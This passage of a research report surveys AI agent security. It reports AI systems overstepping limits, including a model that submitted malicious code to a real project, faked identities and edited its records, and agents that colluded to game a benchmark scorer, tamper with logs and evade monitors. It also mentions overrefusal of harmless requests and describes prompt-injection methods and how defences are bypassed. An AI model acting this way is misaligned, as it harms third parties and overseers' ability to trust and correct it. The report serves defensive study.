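The theft is undisputed, but the sequence of events inside the company comes from Binance's account. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* describes that account as still preliminary, and outside specialists have not yet reviewed it. The FBI attributes the attack to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group, but North Korea denies it.

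It's less clear what the attackers did to the AI tool. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that Binance's statement lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the techniques, while ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool. Either description would fit planted text that misled a model, an ordinary software bug, or a tool that did what a logged-in employee could ask of it. The attackers therefore used the company's own AI tool against it, but prompt injection has not been confirmed.

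Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the use of Binance's own AI. He points out in UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* that the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permissions needed no language model. The attackers used the AI tool to get from one employee's computer to the engineers who worked on the wallets, which was an important step. It is not known whether they could have done this another way, or therefore how much of the $6.3 billion depended on the tool.

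Binance's account mentions an attempt to install a coding tool, but doesn't trace the theft to any code that an AI wrote. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, goes beyond this evidence by blaming vibe coding, which means letting an AI write software from loose instructions.

The AI tool's role also took days to emerge. Experts in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), published the day after the theft, saw no sign that AI had been involved. Binance disclosed the internal tool four days later, after an investigation that few smaller victims could afford.

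Attacks in which criminals use their own AI agents should be counted separately. Check Point describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in which one person used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 and had AI execute 5,317 commands. The attacker put hacking instructions into one of Claude Code's configuration files, so the agent was following its own user's instructions. The case shows what a criminal can do with an agent, but not how easily a stranger can take over someone else's.

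### Why few public disasters prove little

A hidden compromise becomes public only if the victim notices a loss, someone kept the agent's logs and finds the planted text in them, and the company publishes what it learned. Many attacks, like EchoLeak, are designed so that the victim notices nothing, and someone whose password leaked that way might blame a phishing site months later.

As with OWASP's incident count, the absence of known disasters could also mean that few people are attacking seriously. Suppose agents read a billion pages chosen evenly from the October 2025 archive. At the rates that Khodayari and Acharya found, about 8,000 of those pages would contain an injection, and about seven would try to steal data. If agents obeyed 0.6% of the attempts, we would expect 0.04 thefts. If they obeyed 60%, we would expect about four, and quite possibly nobody would trace any of them to an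 agent. On these assumptions, we can hardly use the absence of known disasters to distinguish a resistant agent from one that is a hundred times easier to hijack.

Agents visit some web pages more often than others, and an attacker with a particular victim in mind would send an email rather than plant text on a page. The scarcity of recorded attacks is some evidence against the most alarming claims, because large thefts of money are hard to hide. If planted text could reliably make agents empty bank accounts, criminals would probably do it often enough for banks to notice.

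The low success rate for text from real websites doesn't contradict the high rates in some controlled tests. They measure different attackers.

| Source of the hostile text | Target | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real websites | Closed models summarising a page | 0.6% of runs |
| Instructions already public in AgentDojo | An agent built on GPT-5.2 | 0.2% of attacks |
| People competing for prizes in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
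| A model writing new attacks in AgentRedBench | Eight models | 32% to 81% within five attempts |
| Gray Swan's stronger attacker, trained on the same coding scenarios | Claude Opus 5 without probes | 90.93% of attempts |

The models, tasks and definitions of success differ, so the exact gaps between the rows mean little. But the crude, familiar texts in the first two rows rarely work on recent models, while attackers who put effort into a particular kind of target do far better. A shop whose agent only compares prices on public websites will mostly face the crude texts, but an exchange that holds billions of dollars has to expect attackers who will prepare for months, as Binance's did.

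## Harmful actions without injected instructions

Agents can also do harm when no outsider has planted text or forged a tool call. A user may ask for something harmful, an agent may exceed its authority while doing legitimate work, or several agents may cause harm together. An injection test can't detect these failures because it only checks whether the agent achieved an attacker's goal. If a user asks the email agent to tidy the inbox and it deletes half the messages, the attack success rate is still zero.

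### Harmful requests from the agent's own user

Tests of chatbots check whether the model writes something forbidden. *AgentHarm* (2024) extends these tests to agents by giving them malicious requests that take several tool calls to fulfil. The tools are harmless stand-ins, so the agent can complete every step without affecting anyone. The benchmark also scores how well the agent carries out the task, since a jailbreak may stop a model from refusing but leave it unable to complete the task. Its creators withheld 30% of the tasks to keep them out of training data.

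Developers now run similar tests before a release. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and three other models in its coding agent with 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. It ran each request ten times. A separate test used 112 malicious tasks for agents that operate a computer.

| Model | Refused malicious coding requests | Helped with permitted requests | Refused malicious computer tasks |
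| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% | 93.75% |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 84.68% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 85.71% |
| Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% | 81.70% |

Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests most often, but it also failed to help with about one permitted request in twelve. Opus 5 almost always helped with permitted requests, but it also complied with about one malicious request in nine. The models were tested without the extra safeguards that a finished product may have.

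Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 refused almost the same share of malicious computer tasks, although injected instructions had hijacked Mythos 5 far more often than Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's browser test. A model's resistance to injected instructions is therefore a poor guide to whether it will refuse malicious requests from its own user.

In a separate test, Anthropic measured how well its models could carry out a harmful task, using versions with reduced safety training. Each had to run a political influence campaign for several weeks on simulated social media that banned accounts and limited posting. Opus 5 scored 23.5 out of 32 on discouraging voters and 26 on inflaming social divisions. Anthropic judges that the model would still need substantial human direction in a real campaign. The released versions refused both tasks.

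Anthropic's examples of malicious requests are openly harmful. Someone who hides their purpose, or splits the task into parts that each look innocent, may succeed much more often than these refusal rates suggest.

### Overreach in ordinary work

Anthropic also monitors its internal use of new models. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Opus 5 or an earlier version of it tried to get around a safety classifier or a network restriction. One version guessed common passwords after an accidental logout. Another used a command-line program to open a website although its instructions forbade this. In its reasoning, it mentioned the rule and then argued that the rule didn't apply, and it never told the user.

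The rate is low partly because it is measured per completion. If a completion is one model response, a long task contains many. At 0.01% per response, a task of 200 responses would have about a 2% chance of including at least one attempt, assuming attempts are independent. The true rate per task could be lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit, or higher if the monitor misses attempts.

Unrequested changes were much more common. Anthropic used Claude models to review summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training, and found that the model often added fixes, tests and new files nobody had asked for. In one session, the user asked how a feature worked. The model noticed a bug, considered asking first, then fixed it, added six tests and offered to undo the changes. In every episode the reviewers read in full, the model disclosed its additions, though sometimes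 only in part.

A programmer can usually reverse an unwanted fix. The same behavior is more dangerous in an agent that sends email or makes payments, because the user may be unable to undo the action after learning of it.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

Far more serious overreach occurred in July 2026, when UK AISI was testing seven models on a hacking exercise in which each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cybersecurity filters off. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

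In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also planted prompt injections for other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

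AISI accepts part of the blame because nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering, and some prompts mistakenly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution. But Mythos 5 behaved this way even in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly.

### What the replays showed about motive

During the incident, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character. If it had simply been mistaken, better evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction at the institute and reported the work in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

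1. They took the agent's summary of its own work from just before it submitted the malicious code.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary with simulated tools, and counted how often it attacked.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the exercise.

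After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three other Anthropic models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. For some of these models, the gap between answers and actions was unclear when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

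The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly saying not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. They find it concerning that the model attacked at all, though they note that such an order would normally come from the user or the system prompt, where it might carry more weight. The one plain prohibition did far more to prevent attacks than 16 facts from which the model could have worked out that it shouldn't attack.

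Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that let it continue the task. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a configuration file for Claude, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument like this one, all supporting the claim that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested.

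Errors that all point the same way could have a more innocent cause. Most hacking exercises are simulated, and a model that strongly expects a simulation will misread ambiguous evidence as a sign of one. But this can't explain why Mythos 5 kept attacking in circumstances where it said a real person would be harmed. The researchers suggest that safety training may affect answers to direct questions more than actions in the middle of a long task, but they could not test this without details of the training.

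Anthropic reached a similar view of Mythos 5 based on an earlier incident, in which the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In July, Anthropic attributed this mainly to operational failures, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

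Those statements can mislead automated monitors as well as people. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning after it has acted would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

### How often other models do the same

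Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the incident was a fluke. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and named the permitted target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main explanation found in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
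| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of the attack's expected difficulty. A more capable model using the same reasoning might carry out the attack.

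Anthropic's internal monitoring had found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 tried to get around restrictions about equally often. Here the rate was 1% for Opus 5 and 60% for Mythos 5. A low rate in everyday work may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent will do when it is stuck on a hard task and could make progress through a third party's system.

Even a test designed for this situation gives a rate only for the scenarios it uses. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in the institute's scenarios. In Anthropic's test, these two models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

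The newer Anthropic models also wrote more often that the institute might be testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended and respect the limits they are given. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

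Real incidents this serious appear to be rare, at least at Anthropic. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations, and found four incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems. All four occurred in hacking exercises where someone had left internet access open by mistake. A huge number of the transcripts came from runs that gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so dividing four by 481 million would understate how often it does so when it has the opportunity.

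Milder cases seem far more common. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors or guardrails. Axios's sources said most of the results were not public and had caused no known tangible harm.

### Agents that work together

Also in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. At first, the agents seemed to be trying to steal solutions to the benchmark, as The Decoder reported from OpenAI's account. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then investigated at OpenAI's offices with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

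Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to share an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, they had a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. They then spent days working together to make the scoring software accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 took part in the attack.

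METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. This means developers should make the scorer harder to fool. Better protection for the answers would remove the reason to steal them, but agents would still have a reason to investigate which cheats pass for as long as the scorer can be fooled. The investigators had six days on site and concentrated on one week of activity. The records were also unreliable, since 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

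Communication between agents can make a rare failure widespread. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of discovering a cheat. On average, about one of 1,200 isolated agents would cheat. If the agents share a message board, there is a 70% chance that at least one discovers the cheat (1 − 0.999^1200), and then all of them can use it. Testing agents one at a time would measure the 0.1% chance but not the risk that the cheat spreads.

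Agents can do this without a purpose-built channel. In the institute's incident, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes two similar cases, in which models used a software repository as a message board and shared files through a public hosting site although their task allowed only local files. Anthropic found no coordination in its own four incidents, where the agents each worked alone.

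Harm can also come from misplaced trust between cooperating agents. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the alignment assessment with internal records. The review found reports that Opus 5, when directing other agents, could pass their claims on to the user without checking them. It also found that the assessment barely covered multi-agent systems, and Anthropic plans to add tests for them.

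### Telling a hijacked agent from one that misjudged its authority

The same tool call can result from a planted instruction or from the agent's own poor judgement. Suppose the email agent marks the building manager's notice as read. The flyer may have caused this, or the agent may have decided that marking messages as read was part of summarising them. The log can help the tester tell which happened if it shows that the agent planned the action before opening the flyer. Otherwise, the tester has to rerun the task, changing one thing at a time.

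| Change before the rerun | Agent hijacked by the flyer | Agent that misjudged its authority | Agent that disregards limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the hidden sentence | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Keep the sentence, but have the user forbid changes to the mailbox | May stop or continue | Stops | Continues |

A single rerun of each kind isn't enough. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised its target was real. In most reruns it continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck.

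Real agents also don't fit neatly into one column. An agent that is careless about its authority may need only a little prompting from a planted sentence, so the tester would see the action both with and without the sentence, but at different rates. The difference between the two rates estimates how much the sentence contributed.

Anthropic's incidents include a fairly clear case of misjudged authority. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable over the network. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. There was no planted text for a filter to catch. The prompt did not specify which systems the agent was allowed to attack, and a list of permitted targets might have prevented the mistake.

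## What happens when defences are attacked

Opus 4.7 lacked a list of permitted targets, which is one way to limit an agent's permissions. Besides limiting permissions, developers have five other main ways to defend an agent.

| Defence | How it works | What decides whether an attack gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Developers train the model to give some sources of instructions more weight than others | The model's judgement |
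| Filters | A classifier or second model reads each tool result first and removes or blocks suspicious text | The filter's judgement |
| Action checks | Software or a second model compares each proposed call with the user's request or a written policy | Judgement or a fixed rule, depending on the check |
| Human approval | The framework asks the user before a sensitive call | The user's attention |
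| Limited permissions | The framework allows only certain tools, recipients or addresses | A fixed rule |
| Separation | One model plans without seeing outside text, while another reads the text but can't call tools | How the software passes data between the two models |

The best-known training method is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. As Dingeto and Leeney describe it, the model learns to prioritise instructions in the system prompt over the user's, and the user's over any in tool results. A model trained this way should treat the flyer's hidden sentence as text to read rather than an instruction to follow, because it arrived in a tool result and the user never asked for it.

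Many filters are small classifiers that add little delay, but *PromptArmor* (2025) uses a full language model. With GPT-4.1 as the filter, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 54.53% to zero. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks that nobody had revised to get past the filter.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (October 2025) attacked 12 published defences. Original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

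The researchers used four kinds of attacker. Three were automated: gradient-guided search, reinforcement learning, and a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts. The fourth was human, drawn from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The researchers chose the attackers they expected to work best on each defence, so no defence faced all four.

Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo. One, Meta-SecAlign, is a specially trained model. The table gives the results for the other seven, which were tested on agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

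| Added defence | What it does | User tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters text | 59% | 28% | 90% |
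| Protect AI | Filters text | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 39% | 0% | 71% |

The last column gives the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 tries worked. The median number of tries before the first success was only 13 with no defence, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard.

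The two trained defences against injection did no better. Meta-SecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks was 2%, but the search attack reached 96%. StruQ failed in every case the team tested. Data Sentinel checks whether outside text distracts a model from a secret dummy task, but the attacker still got the protected model to do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy. The other two defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

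Fixed attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so they were useless for comparing defences on it. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in between 47% and 81% with one.

Nasr and colleagues tested defences under conditions that favoured the attacker. Their search attack used the agent's output after every try and, against filters, the filter's confidence score as well. A stranger who emails somebody else's agent sees neither. But some of these filters are free to download, so an attacker can practise on a private copy, and a few dozen tries take little effort.

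People were still stronger attackers than the search attack. Participants collectively broke all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search attack broke 69%. Among participants who tried every scenario, the best broke 75%.

Some of the success rates for single submissions are less discouraging. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON lowered the rate from 11.1% to 0.4%. In another, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting, so differences in who submitted what probably affected these figures. A defence can make each attempt much less likely to work and still fail against someone who keeps trying. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, which make up most of the planted text researchers have found on the public web.

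### Better models and more layers

The models in that study are now old, and training has improved since. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 fixed attacks against agents with no added defence, using a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5.

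According to the paper, the zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark and doesn't establish resistance to adaptive ones. Fable 5 also refused many harmless requests, possibly because AgentDojo looks like a security test. Anthropic's stronger coding attacker, described earlier, gives a better idea of the remaining risk. It still succeeded in nearly a fifth of attempts against Opus 5 with probes.

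An extra layer of defence can also reduce an agent's usefulness by more than the added security justifies. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, AgentDojo's fixed attack worked less than 10% of the time without any defence. The PIGuard filter reduced that to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks, still got past the filter 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attack had succeeded with no filter.

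If two filters each miss one attack in ten and their mistakes are independent, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. An adaptive attacker undermines that independence by searching for text that passes both filters, and Nasr and colleagues still got through when they combined several filters. Layers that examine different things, such as incoming text and outgoing tool calls, should be harder to defeat together, because the attacker must disguise the harmful action as well as the words that cause it.

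### When the wording changes but the leak does not

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tests how much an attack's success depends on wording. The agent summarises a web page while holding an invented secret that it must not disclose. An attack counts as successful only if the agent leaks the secret after reading the hostile page but does not leak it after reading a clean one.

Ten openly worded kinds of attack never worked on GPT-4o. The researchers then rewrote one of them in seven ways, so that sending a secret looked like a routine technical step or the destination looked trustworthy. Two of these versions worked every time and two never did. The researchers also wrote five paraphrases of one successful version. Success rates for these paraphrases ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. An attacker who tried three of them would have about a 96% chance that at least one worked.

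Inventing a new attack was much harder. Thirteen pages built around new ideas failed in all 130 trials. An attacker may therefore need a long time to find a page that works, but can then reuse it with little effort.

Rahman and Kim then tried several defences against the rewritten attacks.

| Defence | Attacks that leaked the secret |
| --- | --- |
| A basic instruction to keep the secret confidential | 31.9% |
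| SecAlign, a trained defence | 32.5% |
| Separate channels for instructions and data | 38.8% |
| An instruction that names specific ways of leaking | 48.8% |
| An instruction that forbids disclosure in any form | 0% |
| A list of allowed destinations | 0% |
| A planner separated from the model that reads the page | 0% |

The differences among the first three rows mean little, since two runs of an identical setup gave 32% and 40%. Removing the basic instruction raised the rate only to 38.1%. The model evidently treated the planted text as part of its task, so a confidentiality rule rarely applied.

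The broad instruction worked, but only because of a single catch-all phrase. The last two defences, the list of allowed destinations and the separated planner, don't depend on recognising an attack. The list blocks any message to an unlisted address, however reasonable it sounds, so it also blocks legitimate messages to new addresses. The separated planner kept 90% of the agent's usefulness.

A list of approved destinations protects data only if outsiders can't read what arrives there. In EchoLeak, stolen data left through a Microsoft service that the browser already trusted. The experiment also used an old model, a single-step agent and a secret with no legitimate use. When the researchers tried the attacks on the ChatGPT product, none of 48 valid trials leaked the secret, and they could not tell which part of the product had prevented the leaks.

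### CaMeL on one email task

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, the best-known design that separates planning from reading, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with a task similar to this one, in which the user asks the agent to find the reply address in the building manager's notice and write that someone will be home at nine.

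```python
notice = find_email(sender="building manager")
contact = ask_reader("Which address takes replies?", notice, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=contact, body="Someone will be home at nine tomorrow.")
```

1. A planning model, which sees the user's request and the tool descriptions but no email, writes this program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the email as `notice`. The planner never sees its text.
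3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only a value in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels `contact` as derived from an email, because the address could be the work of an outsider.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a rule that mail may go to a trusted recipient without further checks. If the address is unknown, the framework asks the user.

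Suppose the notice contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The program has no line that forwards mail, and the model that reads the instruction can't call a tool. But the hidden text could still make that model give the stranger's address as the manager's. Willison's 2023 design had the two models but no labels, so it would have sent the message to the stranger. CaMeL's rule holds the message until the user approves it.

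### What CaMeL guarantees

Security engineers call the main guarantee control-flow integrity. For agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues define it as limiting tool calls and their order to those allowed by a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

The trusted information includes tool descriptions, so the guarantee doesn't cover tool poisoning. It also doesn't ensure that the data is true. If the user asks when the water will be off and a forged notice gives the wrong time, the agent can follow its plan correctly and still give a false answer.

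Labels and rules limit the damage that false data can do, but somebody has to write and update the rules. Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledge that users may tire of approving actions. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. Microsoft's red team bypassed human approval more consistently than any other safeguard, so rules that often require user approval may protect less than they appear to.

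The software that tracks labels also has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL can miss information revealed by a step that the program skips. For example, if a program changes a value only when an account balance is low, an unchanged value reveals that the balance is not low, but the interpreter adds no label because it never ran the line that changes the value. The outer loop that retries failed programs can also leak a secret gradually, since each blocked attempt reveals something about the data that caused the block.

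Garby and colleagues wrote their own agent in a small programming language and used the proof checker Lean to verify that labels follow data everywhere. The proof allows an exception when the plan explicitly marks outside data as trustworthy, which some tasks require. In AgentDojo's banking environment, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

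### The cost in completed tasks

Several papers report rerunning CaMeL on AgentDojo, with very different results. Besides Garby and colleagues' paper, they include the papers on two competing defences, *SecureClaw* (2026) and *APEX*, and Choi and colleagues' study of forged data.

| Test | Comparison | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *APEX*, all four environments | 88.7% with no defence | 76.3% |
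| Choi and colleagues, strict version | 86.5% with no defence | 36.5% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, with GPT-5.2 | 66.7% with CaMeL's rules off | 37.5% with the rules on |
| *SecureClaw*, all four environments | 60.8% with SecureClaw | 29.9% |

The models and settings differ, but the rules clearly account for much of the drop in completed tasks. When Garby and colleagues switched the rules on, the number of completed banking tasks fell by almost half. The rules forbid some tasks outright, such as paying a bill whose details come from an untrusted file.

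The rules seemed to add little security. In Garby and colleagues' tests of two models, five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the rules off and none of 588 with them on. But AgentDojo is a poor test of rules about data. In 97 of the 144 banking combinations, the attacker needs a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never include, so separating the models is usually enough. Choi and colleagues' forged facts were a harder test of the rules, and CaMeL's strict version stopped all of them.

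CaMeL is also much slower than filters and defences that only change the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes finer-grained authorisation of tool calls.

Part of the drop in completed tasks may shrink as planners improve. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They tested it with no data rules switched on, so these figures measure only the effect of planning before seeing any data.

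### Extending CaMeL beyond one agent

A group of agents can still be attacked when each agent is protected separately. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. One read a database, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The coordinator put a summary of the database into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent therefore followed an instruction planted in the database and sent private data to a stranger.

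The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction channel. In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. In the industrial benchmark, the extra protection reduced task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

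Agents that operate a screen are harder to fit into the design because they normally look at the screen before choosing each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in different cases, such as when a cookie notice appears. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

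An attacker can still exploit these branches. If the plan says to close any cookie notice, a fake notice may lead the agent to click a malicious advertisement. Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, which restricts the operations an agent may perform on a website. COBRA can't yet judge free-form text or detect a harmful effect behind a valid request. *CapLite* (2026) adapts this general approach to small models without relying on them to write their own security rules.

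Most of this work consists of research prototypes, though it has attracted some commercial interest. Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote the CaMeL paper, now works at AI Sequrity Company, which contributed to both the multi-agent and the screen-based versions. By contrast, the safeguards Anthropic tests in its own products are mainly trained models, probes and classifiers.

### Whether newer defences faced an adaptive attacker

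Dingeto and Leeney released AgentRedGuard with their benchmark. It is a small classifier that screens each tool result before it reaches the agent. They tested it on scenarios where an attack had already worked without a guard.

| Agent's model | Attack success without the filter | With the filter | Reduction in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.1% | 11.0% | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.7% | 10.4% | 75.3 |
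| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9% | 10.9% | 77.0 |

AgentRedGuard raised no false alarms on 110 realistic harmless results. In a related test, Meta's PromptGuard 2 detected none of the attacks. However, Dingeto and Leeney replayed the same texts with AgentRedGuard on, without letting the attacker adapt to it. This is a good way to measure the filter's effect on existing attacks, but it does not test the filter against texts written to get past it.

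The filter's developers tested it on texts from attacker models that had played no part in its training. Detection fell from 99.2% to 85.5% for attacks by GPT-5.4 mini and to 90.0% for attacks by Gemini 3 Flash. If each new text independently has a 14.5% chance of evading the filter, there is a 79% chance that at least one of ten will get through (1 − 0.855^10). Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and the agent may ignore a text that gets through. Still, the filter relies on what its developers call surface markers, and *The Framing Gap* shows how easily an attacker can change those once one attack works.

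AgentSentry, the defence from Zhang and colleagues, checks whether outside text caused an agent's proposed action. Before the agent acts on a tool result, it repeats the step with a cleaned version of the result, without executing anything. If the proposed action changes, the outside text probably caused the original one. AgentSentry then removes the instructions from that text and lets the agent continue.

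Zhang and colleagues tested three families of attack on AgentDojo with three different models and observed no successful attacks. The agents completed 76.10% of user tasks while under attack, and false alarms occurred in 2% to 5% of harmless cases. The paper also includes adaptive attacks, but they are not part of the AgentDojo result. Forged facts could be a particular problem for this method because it deliberately preserves information relevant to the task, and a false account number in a bill appears relevant.

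*APEX* gives more detailed evidence on adaptive attacks. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the defence turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and where each argument may come from. It rejects any call the contract doesn't justify. It also plants random markers in parts of the outside text that the task has no reason to use, and blocks any action that contains one. The attack success rate was zero on five of six benchmarks and 0.56% on the sixth. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 86.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 88.7% without a defence.

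The researchers then used existing automated attackers that revise their texts, a different one for each kind of tool.

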